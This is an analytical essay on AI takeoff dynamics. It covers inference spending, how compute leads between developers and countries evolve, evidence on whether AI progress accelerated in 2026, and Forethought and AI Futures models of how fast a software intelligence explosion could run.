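Users can also buy capability after training by paying for a model to reason longer or try more answers. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times the inference compute per task improves results about as much as five times the pretraining compute. Spending 100 times as much per task would then improve results about as much as a training run 25 times as large, which adds 13 to 21 ECI points. At the recent pace of progress, a user who spends that much would get the capability 11 to 18 months before someone who spends the normal amount.

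But the same chips can then handle only 1% as many tasks at a time. A developer that could run a million copies with the usual compute for each could run only 10,000 with 100 times as much. Ord infers that the first AI systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers do, in which case researchers could study them before they had much effect on the economy. The higher cost would also delay their effect on AI research. Using 100 times the compute on one automated researcher makes sense only if it achieves more than the 100 weaker ones that could have run on the same chips.

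Ord expects users to have unequal access. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he pointed to OpenAI's plan for a subscription tier at ten times the price. The advantage of paying more is temporary if costs keep falling. If they fall 13-fold each year, a result that is 100 times too expensive for most users becomes affordable in about 22 months. If they fall threefold each year, it takes more than four years. Here too, the head start grows with the logarithm of spending, so someone willing to pay 10,000 times the normal price gets only twice the head start of someone willing to pay 100 times.

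According to Forethought's essay, extra inference should help most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The essay also notes that in early 2025 many methods stopped improving beyond a certain amount of inference. Some, such as OpenAI's o3, could use much more. It kept improving on ARC-AGI with up to 10,000 times the compute of the company's smallest reasoning model.

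It is harder to say how much of the overall progress in AI agents comes from heavier spending. Ord objects in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that METR's time-horizon charts leave out what the agents cost to run. If task length and cost per task both triple each year, agents' cost for an hour's worth of human work stays the same. If cost grows faster than task length, the best agents become less competitive with people on cost, and part of the trend reflects budgets that few users have. However, capping spending on each task at a small fraction of what a person would charge barely slows the trend in time horizons. Heavy spending can therefore make a capability available sooner, but it probably doesn't explain most of the trend.

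### Does a small lead grow?

Once AI systems do the research, a developer's lead could help it get further ahead. Suppose two developers have identical chips and follow the same research equation, but one starts three months before the other and neither learns from the other. The follower then reaches every level of capability exactly three months after the leader, whatever the value of r. The gap in points depends on r, because it equals the leader's progress over the last three months.

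The table uses the earlier worked example, with β at 0.5, a slope of 6.5 and a first doubling of algorithmic efficiency that takes three months.

| Months since the leader started | Gap in points at r = 0.8 | Gap at r = 1 | Gap at r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| 24 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 11 |
| 30 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 21 |

If r is below one, the leader slows down and the follower gradually catches up. If r is above one, the leader speeds up, and after 30 months a three-month head start has grown into a gap almost as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

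Catching up at r = 0.8 depends on having equal chips. A developer with ten times as many chips for research has ten times the research effort at any given level of efficiency, and its algorithms improve 10^λ times as fast. At r = 0.8, that is 2.5 times as fast. If the two developers start with equally good algorithms, the richer one's are worth 29 points more after two years, in addition to the 15 points from its larger training runs. The ratio of their efficiencies keeps rising towards

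k^(r/(1−r))

which for k = 10 is 10,000, or 60 points. Diminishing returns put a limit on the gap but don't remove it. At r = 1.25, the richer developer's algorithms improve 4.2 times as fast, so its model diverges in less than nine months, while the poorer developer's takes three years.

### How quickly can followers copy?

These calculations assume that developers learn nothing from one another. In practice they read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and train models on the output of better ones. Suppose a follower gets every new algorithm after a delay of D years and has a kth of the leader's training compute. The gap is then

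S₁ − S₂ = a (g_A D + ln k)

If efficiency triples each year, a six-month delay in copying adds only 3.6 points to the leader's lead at a slope of 6.5, much less than the 15 points that a tenfold advantage in research would add in the long run if r were one and nobody could copy. But if the leader's efficiency doubled every month, the same delay would add 27 points. Copying therefore keeps a lead small when progress is steady, but is much less effective during an explosion.

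Copying may help explain why actual gaps have been smaller than the curve predicts. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 14 times as much training compute as a Qwen3 reasoning model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released two weeks earlier. The curve predicts a gap of 10 to 17 points, but GPT-5 scored only about four points higher. Grok 4, released the same summer, used about 100 times the Qwen model's compute and scored less than two points higher. Although the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and Alibaba may have prepared its model more closely for public tests, training compute was a poor guide to these three models' scores.

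The Qwen model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters. Comparisons between open-weight and closed models give the best measurements of how far followers lag. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were on average eight ECI points and four months behind closed models from January to May 2026, whereas the lag was three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The four-month figure treats an open model as caught up when its score is not significantly lower than the closed model's. The lag is six months if catching up requires a higher score.

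More recent figures are similar. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best public closed model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, so owning a lot of compute evidently doesn't guarantee a better model.

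The true lag is probably longer than these figures suggest. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. In cybersecurity, Barry puts the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. All these comparisons also leave out models the leading companies use internally but haven't released.

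Unreleased models matter most for takeoff. A follower can't train on the output of a model it can't access, so a leader that kept its best systems for its own research would be harder to copy. Leaders can also restrict the copying of released models. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

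A follower that stole the parameters of the leader's model would still have to pay to run it, and with a tenth of the leader's chips it could run only a tenth as many copies. Ord argues that stolen and open-weight models become less valuable as the cost of good results shifts from training to inference. After copying, two developers' models can therefore score about the same while one developer still has ten times as many automated researchers.

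### One data centre is not a training budget

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes a similar point about countries. It predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that America's real advantage was its much larger stock of chips.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a November 2026 report which estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the AI company SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Part of the difference is in the quality of the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that Horinger has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, while its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives 946 megawatts for Colossus 2. Horinger has 18% of the power but only 7% of the computing capacity, so it gets about 40% as much computation from each watt.

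Putting this 14-fold ratio into the equation gives a lead of 11 to 17 points, or 9 to 15 months. However, the ratio compares two data centres, which is different from the gap in compute between two developers. The owner of a data centre may not be the one training models there. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 but Anthropic as its user. A developer can also use several sites, and can divide each one between training, experiments and serving customers.

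Training compute also depends on how long a run lasts. If a developer used all of Horinger for six months and a rival used all of Colossus 2 for one month, their training compute would differ by a factor of only 2.4, worth 3 to 6 points. But the longer run would delay the model by five months and leave those chips unavailable for other work.

Horinger also has a small part of China's total compute. Its present capacity is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. That implies a national total of about two million, of which Horinger would have 4%.

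National totals are a better guide to the gap between countries. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If developers in both countries used the same share of their new compute to train their best models, the sevenfold ratio would produce a gap of 8 to 13 points, or 7 to 11 months. This is longer than most measured lags but close to the gap on private benchmarks. The shares may well differ, since a country with ten companies training similar models gets less from its chips than one that concentrates them on a single run.

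The gap between the countries could also grow. If two developers' training compute grows at different rates g₁ and g₂, the difference in their scores changes by

a (g₁ − g₂)

points a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% as much in 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. If China's training compute fell behind America's by the same factor of four, the gap would grow by 3 to 4.5 points a year. Smuggled chips would reduce that, but money is a further constraint, because China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

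## Is AI progress already accelerating?

The number of months of lead that a compute advantage gives depends on the pace of progress, which may have changed in 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Developers normally keep these losses secret. Pachocki thinks that AI's intelligence comes mainly from training better and better predictors of text, and that most other techniques only make use of it. If he is right, the loss should be a good guide to how fast AI is advancing.

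OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this loss is the average negative natural log of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 0.91 therefore means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−0.91), or about 40%. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

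*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After a break in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of about four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

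Standard scaling laws would instead suggest that the loss falls by a little less each year if effective compute grows at a steady rate. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. A developer whose best model is at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months at the new pace, but would need almost three years at the old one.

### A sudden break or a late arrival

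Most of the early fall in loss came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the loss then hardly changed for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure and that the steady decline began only with GPT-5.3. METR's slow line therefore averages one large drop and a long plateau.

The plateau could be partly a measurement error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the average loss per token rises by about 5% even though the model is no worse. A real improvement from 0.91 to 0.86 would then look like almost no change. This could hide progress in 2024, but it couldn't produce the steep fall in 2026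 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. He objects that newer models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found little sign of this problem in open-weight models. The models' losses on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated, and the main results didn't change with the material used. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small.

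If the fall is real, it may still have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied all the improvements its researchers had found in the meantime, and then trained larger models in quick succession on chips it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been enough time for that, since outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

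A rough calculation supports gw. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and pretraining algorithms improve threefold, as most estimates suggest. Effective compute then grows about 13-fold a year, and with OpenAI's 2020 exponent of 0.05, the loss should fall from 0.91 to about 0.80 in the first year. The flat years were further from this prediction than the steep ones. The loss fell by only 0.022 a year in the flat years, a fifth of the predicted amount, and later by 0.156 a year, 1.4 times the predicted amount.

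GPT-4.5's result casts some doubt on this calculation. The model was larger than its predecessors but still reached only 0.876, so loss on OpenAI's code may fall much more slowly with compute than an exponent of 0.05 implies. If so, the old pace was close to normal and the new pace is hard to explain by scaling.

Anthropic's data fit gw's account fairly well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper, published his company's loss curve on 4 December. The curve runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.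 According to Techkoll, METR thinks part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Anthropic would then have had less to catch up on, but catching up at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss would fall faster at all.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan objects to relying on loss mainly because it doesn't capture anything a model learns after pretraining, especially from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, gives Kaplan's AECI scores for four OpenAI models. The AECI is a variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index with a similar scale.

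| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. A gain that large would otherwise take about 30 times as much effective compute at an index slope of 6.5, and about 250 times as much at a slope of 4. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Some of it comes from extra inference compute. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points lower than o3.

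The same is true of Anthropic's models on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Progress in 2024 was unusually fast, though anyone who followed only the loss would have concluded that it had almost stopped.

Kaplan was responding to Pachocki's proposal that developers agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. Two of Kaplan's objections to such a limit are that a developer can change its loss figure by changing the training mix or the format of the test, and that the limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The first objection also applies to using the figure to measure a trend, though before November 2026 OpenAI had little reason to manipulate a number it didn't publish.

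Ivanov's data give an idea of how much progress is not reflected in a base model's loss. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, Ivanov predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its base model. Among models with equal loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress would have happened even if base models had not improved. The proportion may differ for closed models, and developers who could no longer improve their base models would probably put more effort into other ways of raising performance.

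The acceleration in loss should still have shown up in the capability scores. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would raise scores by about 56 points a year, more than three times the 16.6 points a year that Epoch AI now estimates for the best models. One pair of models is a poor basis for a forecast, and GPT-4.5 probably also had newer post-training. But even if the growth in scores had only doubled in February, it would have added about 12 points by November, and Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time.

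Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a 5 December note, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that uses extra tokens well can work through a long problem, check its answer and try again. Scores on benchmarks that allow this depend on both abilities.

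If OpenAI mainly improved its models' use of tokens in 2024 and 2025 and their predictions in 2026, its scores could have risen in a nearly straight line. The steep fall in loss would then have replaced a source of progress that was running low. This would reassure anyone worried about an explosion, because the overall pace would be unchanged. But a developer that sped up both kinds of improvement at once could progress much faster than the recent trend.

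### Where the capability indices bend

The capability indices do show an acceleration, but it came earlier. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The contrast between 6 and 14 points a year is larger because it comes from separate lines fitted to ordinary and reasoning models. Time horizons also began to grow faster, but estimates differ on how much. Epoch AI finds that their growth became 40% faster in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the doubling time for recent models has halved from seven months to about three and a half, which raises annual growth from 3.3-fold to tenfold.

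Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried to distinguish a single change of pace from a continuing acceleration, which would have very different implications. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, including a straight line, an exponential, and a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. It first fitted each curve to only the early data and checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

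A pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, was the best predictor of the ECI, the time horizon (on a log scale) and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. If AI were speeding up its own development, progress would tend to steepen continually, so this result favours a one-off change of method. It doesn't rule out such feedback, because several continually steepening curves predicted individual measures almost as well.

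The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that developers haven't trained them much for. The three measures that did show acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than a general index suggests, though WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models.

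In Epoch AI's data, the score of OpenAI's best model rose about 10 points in the 26 months from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. It then jumped 14 points in seven months, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to o1 in December, and rose about 10 more in the following year, to GPT-5.2. Progress after the jump was about twice as fast as before it but much slower than during it.

Anthropic's best scores show no such jump in 2024. They rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the early models' scores are too uncertain to identify any smaller break. METR later reported that Anthropic's rate of progress on the AECI had roughly doubled, to about 29 points a year.

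Many people attributed this later break to AI agents that help with AI research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests that Anthropic was going through the same change OpenAI had gone through earlier. On this account, the industry's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's, since OpenAI had the best models for a while. Anthropic sped up in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and then took the lead. If AI agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, one might expect some company to progress four times as fast as its original trend, but each has sped up only once. Nobody credited agents with the first break, because they weren't good enough at the time. Large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both breaks if Anthropic adopted it later than OpenAI did.

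Kaplan's figures fit this explanation poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, only eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and scored 10 points more at nearly the same loss. Anthropic was evidently already getting a lot from training after pretraining, well before its break. nostalgebraist could answer that Anthropic only did this training at a truly large scale later. Anthropic could confirm that by publishing how much compute it spent on reinforcement learning for each model.

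It is also uncertain whether Anthropic's trend has a new slope at all. METR's published graph leaves out most of the underlying data because METR wasn't allowed to share it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in several ways and found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the points quite well. One unusually large training run could cause a jump, but a lasting change of slope needs a lasting cause. METR argues that a jump alone can't account for the data, and is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't start to grow faster. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times its old speed for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice its old speed, but allows that the pattern may be noise.

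### How much could AI's own work explain?

AI companies are using much more AI in their research. At OpenAI, the share of research compute going to internal coding inference has risen 100-fold. According to dprkay's reading of a chart published by OpenAI, the 90th-percentile researcher's token use doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500 a day. If that figure is based on list prices and the true cost is a tenth as much, the true cost is $750 a day. Five more doublings at the same speed would take six months and raise it to $24,000 a day, so growth this fast can't last long unless tokens become much cheaper.

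These figures measure how much AI the companies use, and usage can grow much faster than the research it produces. For example, an engineer may run ten agents on a problem and keep the work of one. Researchers also disagree about what has sped up their work. Of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report on Anthropic, two mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another Anthropic researcher favoured an explanation that the published report redacts and describes only as a factor other than AI.

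The research equation can be used to estimate how much extra research effort an acceleration would take. Suppose half of Anthropic's yearly gain in points used to come from more training compute and half from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total gain to double. That takes three times the research effort if no work is duplicated (λ = 1), and nine times if λ is 0.5. Both figures would be higher if they accounted for research getting harder.

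Even the doubtful fourfold productivity gain in Anthropic's staff survey may be too small to explain the whole doubling. If labour has a weight of one third in research, quadrupling productivity would raise the yearly gain in points by only about 30% at λ = 1 and 13% at λ = 0.5. AI assistance could still explain the whole doubling if experiment compute limits research much less than that weight implies and little of the extra work is duplicated.

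The fall in OpenAI's loss is even harder to explain this way. If no work were duplicated, a fourfold increase in total research effort would make algorithms improve four times as fast. That is only the bottom of METR's range of four to ten, and pretraining progress would speed up that much only if all of it came from better algorithms.

Timing also counts against feedback as the original cause. A new method can't affect any score until a developer has trained a model with it, which dprkay guesses takes three to six months for improvements in pretraining. OpenAI's break in February 2026 would therefore reflect research from about autumn 2025, and Anthropic's break in late 2025 research from around the middle of that year. The AI agents available then were much weaker than those behind the recent rise in usage.

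Feedback may nevertheless be growing now. Much pretraining progress has come from better data, and *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could make many such improvements simply by testing one dataset against another. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. This suggests that such an avalanche did not cause the fall in loss in 2026.

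### Telling input, one-time gains and feedback apart

AI progress could accelerate because of faster growth in chips, staff and data, a one-time gain such as a new training method, or feedback in which better AI speeds up AI research. These causes can work together. According to gw, for example, OpenAI had both a backlog of methods and a stock of unused chips.

Reinforcement learning shows how a one-time gain can look like a new trend for a year or more. Suppose a developer at first uses 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, then increases it tenfold every six months. After a year the two are equal, and reinforcement learning compute has grown 100-fold while total training compute has only about doubled. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as total training compute. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues on these grounds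 that the acceleration in time horizons may turn out to be a one-time gain that moves the long-run trend forward by less than a year. According to the post, some 2025 models already used almost as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share may now be too high to double again. Growth in the best ECI scores hasn't slowed since, but Anthropic's later burst of progress could have hidden a slowdown at OpenAI.

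The explanations make different predictions about data that the companies already have.

| Data | More input | One-time gain | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss plotted against training compute | New models stay on the old curve | New models drop to a lower curve and then follow it | New models fall further and further below the old curve |
| Dates of the main discoveries | Little effect | Mostly before the acceleration, as a backlog or a single new method | Increasingly after AI agents became useful |
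| Timing at different companies | When each company's budget grows faster | When each company adopts the method | Soon after each company gets better AI researchers |
| Pace if outside inputs stop growing | Falls | Falls back towards the old rate | Keeps rising if the feedback is strong enough |

Raschka would still like OpenAI to share the plot in the first row. It would show whether the 2026 models simply used more compute, and would test gw's claim about larger runs. It couldn't separate a backlog of human discoveries from new discoveries by AI, because both make training more efficient. To tell them apart, OpenAI would have to retrain small models with methods from different dates and record who or what found each improvement. Similar records for reinforcement learning would test nostalgebraist's argument.

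Waiting will also help. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's best score would rise by nearly 15 points in the next six months, compared with about 7 at its old pace. That difference would be visible despite errors of several points in each score. Distinguishing a steady 29 points a year from an acceleration would take longer. If the pace rose evenly by half over a year, the score would end that year only 7 points higher than if the pace had stayed the same. And because budgets are also growing, even a clear acceleration wouldn't prove that progress could keep accelerating without that growth.

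Capability indices may become less useful for detecting acceleration just as the question becomes urgent. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. dprkay suggests that the ECI may be biased towards straight-line trends, since people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do. A direct measure of research speed would avoid both problems. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to track how much AI speeds up the company's AI research, among other measures, and to share data with OpenAI and others.

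## How fast would a takeoff be, and where would it stop?

Even if AI progress could sustain its own acceleration, a takeoff might be fast or slow. In the earlier worked example, a million-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency takes 30 months if r is 1.25, where progress keeps speeding up, and 125 months if r is 0.8, where it keeps slowing down. If automating research also made it eight times as fast from the first day, the gain at r = 0.8 would take only 16 months, about half as long as at r = 1.25 without the jump. So progress that starts fast enough can stay ahead of accelerating progress for quite a while, even as it slows down.

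Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) combines the size of this first jump with two other unknowns: how r changes as software improves, and how far software can improve. In it, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate what happens after a developer replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold, while the stock of chips stays the same.

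### The first jump

One way to estimate the jump is to use a formula that gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. Thinking 30 times as fast then speeds up software progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers helps less, because some of them duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.6, it speeds up progress by a further factor of 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8, for a combined speedup of about 15 times.

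Forethought also cites a survey of five AI researchers, who guessed on average that AI progress as a whole would become about five times as fast. If software accounts for half of progress, that means software progress would become ten times as fast. When the researchers estimated separate gains, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a factor of 28.

The simulation uses initial speed-ups from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Forethought chose fairly low numbers because weaker AI systems will probably have sped up research already and used up some of the easy improvements. Doubling the initial speed-up halves every duration in the simulation, and the chosen values are based on a handful of guesses and a formula with assumed exponents.

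### A year of software progress on fixed chips

After the jump, each doubling of software takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. The exponent p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when research labour doubles. A "doubling of software" here means any improvement as useful as running twice as many AI researchers, and Forethought assumes that recent doublings took about three months each.

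Here, r falls by the same amount with every doubling, instead of staying constant as in the earlier example. It reaches zero at the limit, where no amount of research can improve software further. If r starts at r₀, acceleration therefore ends once software has completed a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings between its starting level and the limit. For r₀ = 1.2, that is only a sixth of them.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
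|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research at the start, r₀ | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of extra labour on the pace, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

At the median values, the first doubling takes 11 days. If software supplied half of recent progress, a limit 11 years away means 22 years of software progress, or 88 doublings. Doublings get shorter for about four and a half months, until each takes just under nine days, and then get longer. Software doubles about 35 times in the first year and about 11 times in the second.

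If the pace had stayed at its starting level, there would have been 32 doublings in the first year. So in the median case, nearly all of the speed comes from the first jump, and very little comes from the acceleration that "intelligence explosion" refers to. This changes if r starts well above one.

We can convert these results into index points using Forethought's estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, one year of progress equals 9 to 15 ECI points, for slopes from 4 to 6.5. The table holds p and the distance to the limit at their medians.

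| Initial speed-up | r₀ | Doublings of software in the first year | Years of AI progress at the recent pace | ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.6 | 12 | 1.5 | 14 to 22 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 35 | 4.4 | 41 to 66 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 82 | 10 | 95 to 154 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 9 | 1.1 | 10 to 17 |
| 32 | 1.2 | 53 | 6.7 | 61 to 100 |

In the median case, AI systems that already match human AI researchers would improve in a year, without any new chips, by about two or three times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At r₀ = 2.4, they would improve by four to six times that gap, with more than nine tenths of the gain coming in the first four months.

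Drawing all four inputs at random, Forethought finds about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress happen within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. The chances of fitting the same progress into four months are about 40% and 10%. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers. They conclude more broadly that over a year, progress could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been and might be more than ten times as fast. It wouldn't be 30 times as fast without a new paradigm, because that would take a 10^30-fold gain in effective compute, far beyond the highest limit they consider.

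These results assume that a shortage of chips for experiments doesn't limit the pace of software progress. In one case, Forethought considers a limit of about 30 times the present pace. That would hardly affect the median run, where software progress peaks at about 11 times its recent pace. It would mainly rule out the most extreme runs, such as at r₀ = 2.4, where progress would otherwise reach about 460 times its recent pace.

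### An earlier model of the whole economy

In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson had already modelled an earlier part of the transition, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, or 37 to 60 ECI points, though anything from tenfold to 100 million-fold seemed plausible.

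Without help from AI, the transition would take eight years by a rough calculation and 12 by a more detailed model of human investment. Letting AI speed up software research, chip research and economic growth cut the 12 years to five. When Davidson varied all the inputs at random, the median was about three years, and 80% of the results were between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after the transition, mainly because AI would multiply research effort on software more than tenfold.

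The report is now mostly of historical interest. Its rough calculation assumes that effective compute grows only about threefold a year, but at the recent rate of tenfold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes four years even without help from AI. The model also ignores delays in deploying AI. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten described trying the interactive version and finding it hard to avoid an explosion. Two assumptions that each prevented one were that extra researchers working in parallel add very little and that a few tasks hold back all the others.

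### Judgement about experiments

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, puts more weight on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI first takes over all of a developer's coding, then matches the best human researcher's taste, and then improves itself without human help. Faster coding matters less and less along the way because the developer runs short of chips for experiments, so further acceleration has to come mainly from learning more from each experiment.

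In the research equation, suppose the number of experiments is fixed and their average value grows as A^m. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^(m − β), so better taste alone can sustain acceleration if m exceeds β. With median inputs it can't, because each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the last.

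With inputs from Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance in under three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. His figures aren't directly comparable with Forethought's, because they assume an earlier starting point and a stock of chips that keeps growing. The inputs for taste are also hard to check. The project estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AI had moved from the level of weak humans to that of strong ones on various other measures.

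In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project assumes that the ECI rises linearly with the log of effective compute, as S does in its equation. It puts the top score at 161, rising by 15 points a year. Lifland now expects taste to improve somewhat faster, because of a forthcoming evaluation. But the new version also simulates the training of each leading model, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

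A slower takeoff can still produce large gains. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a model with eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and does not require full automation of coding or superhuman taste. In most of its simulations, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035. If all of that efficiency gain went into training better models, it would add between 28 and 105 ECI points.

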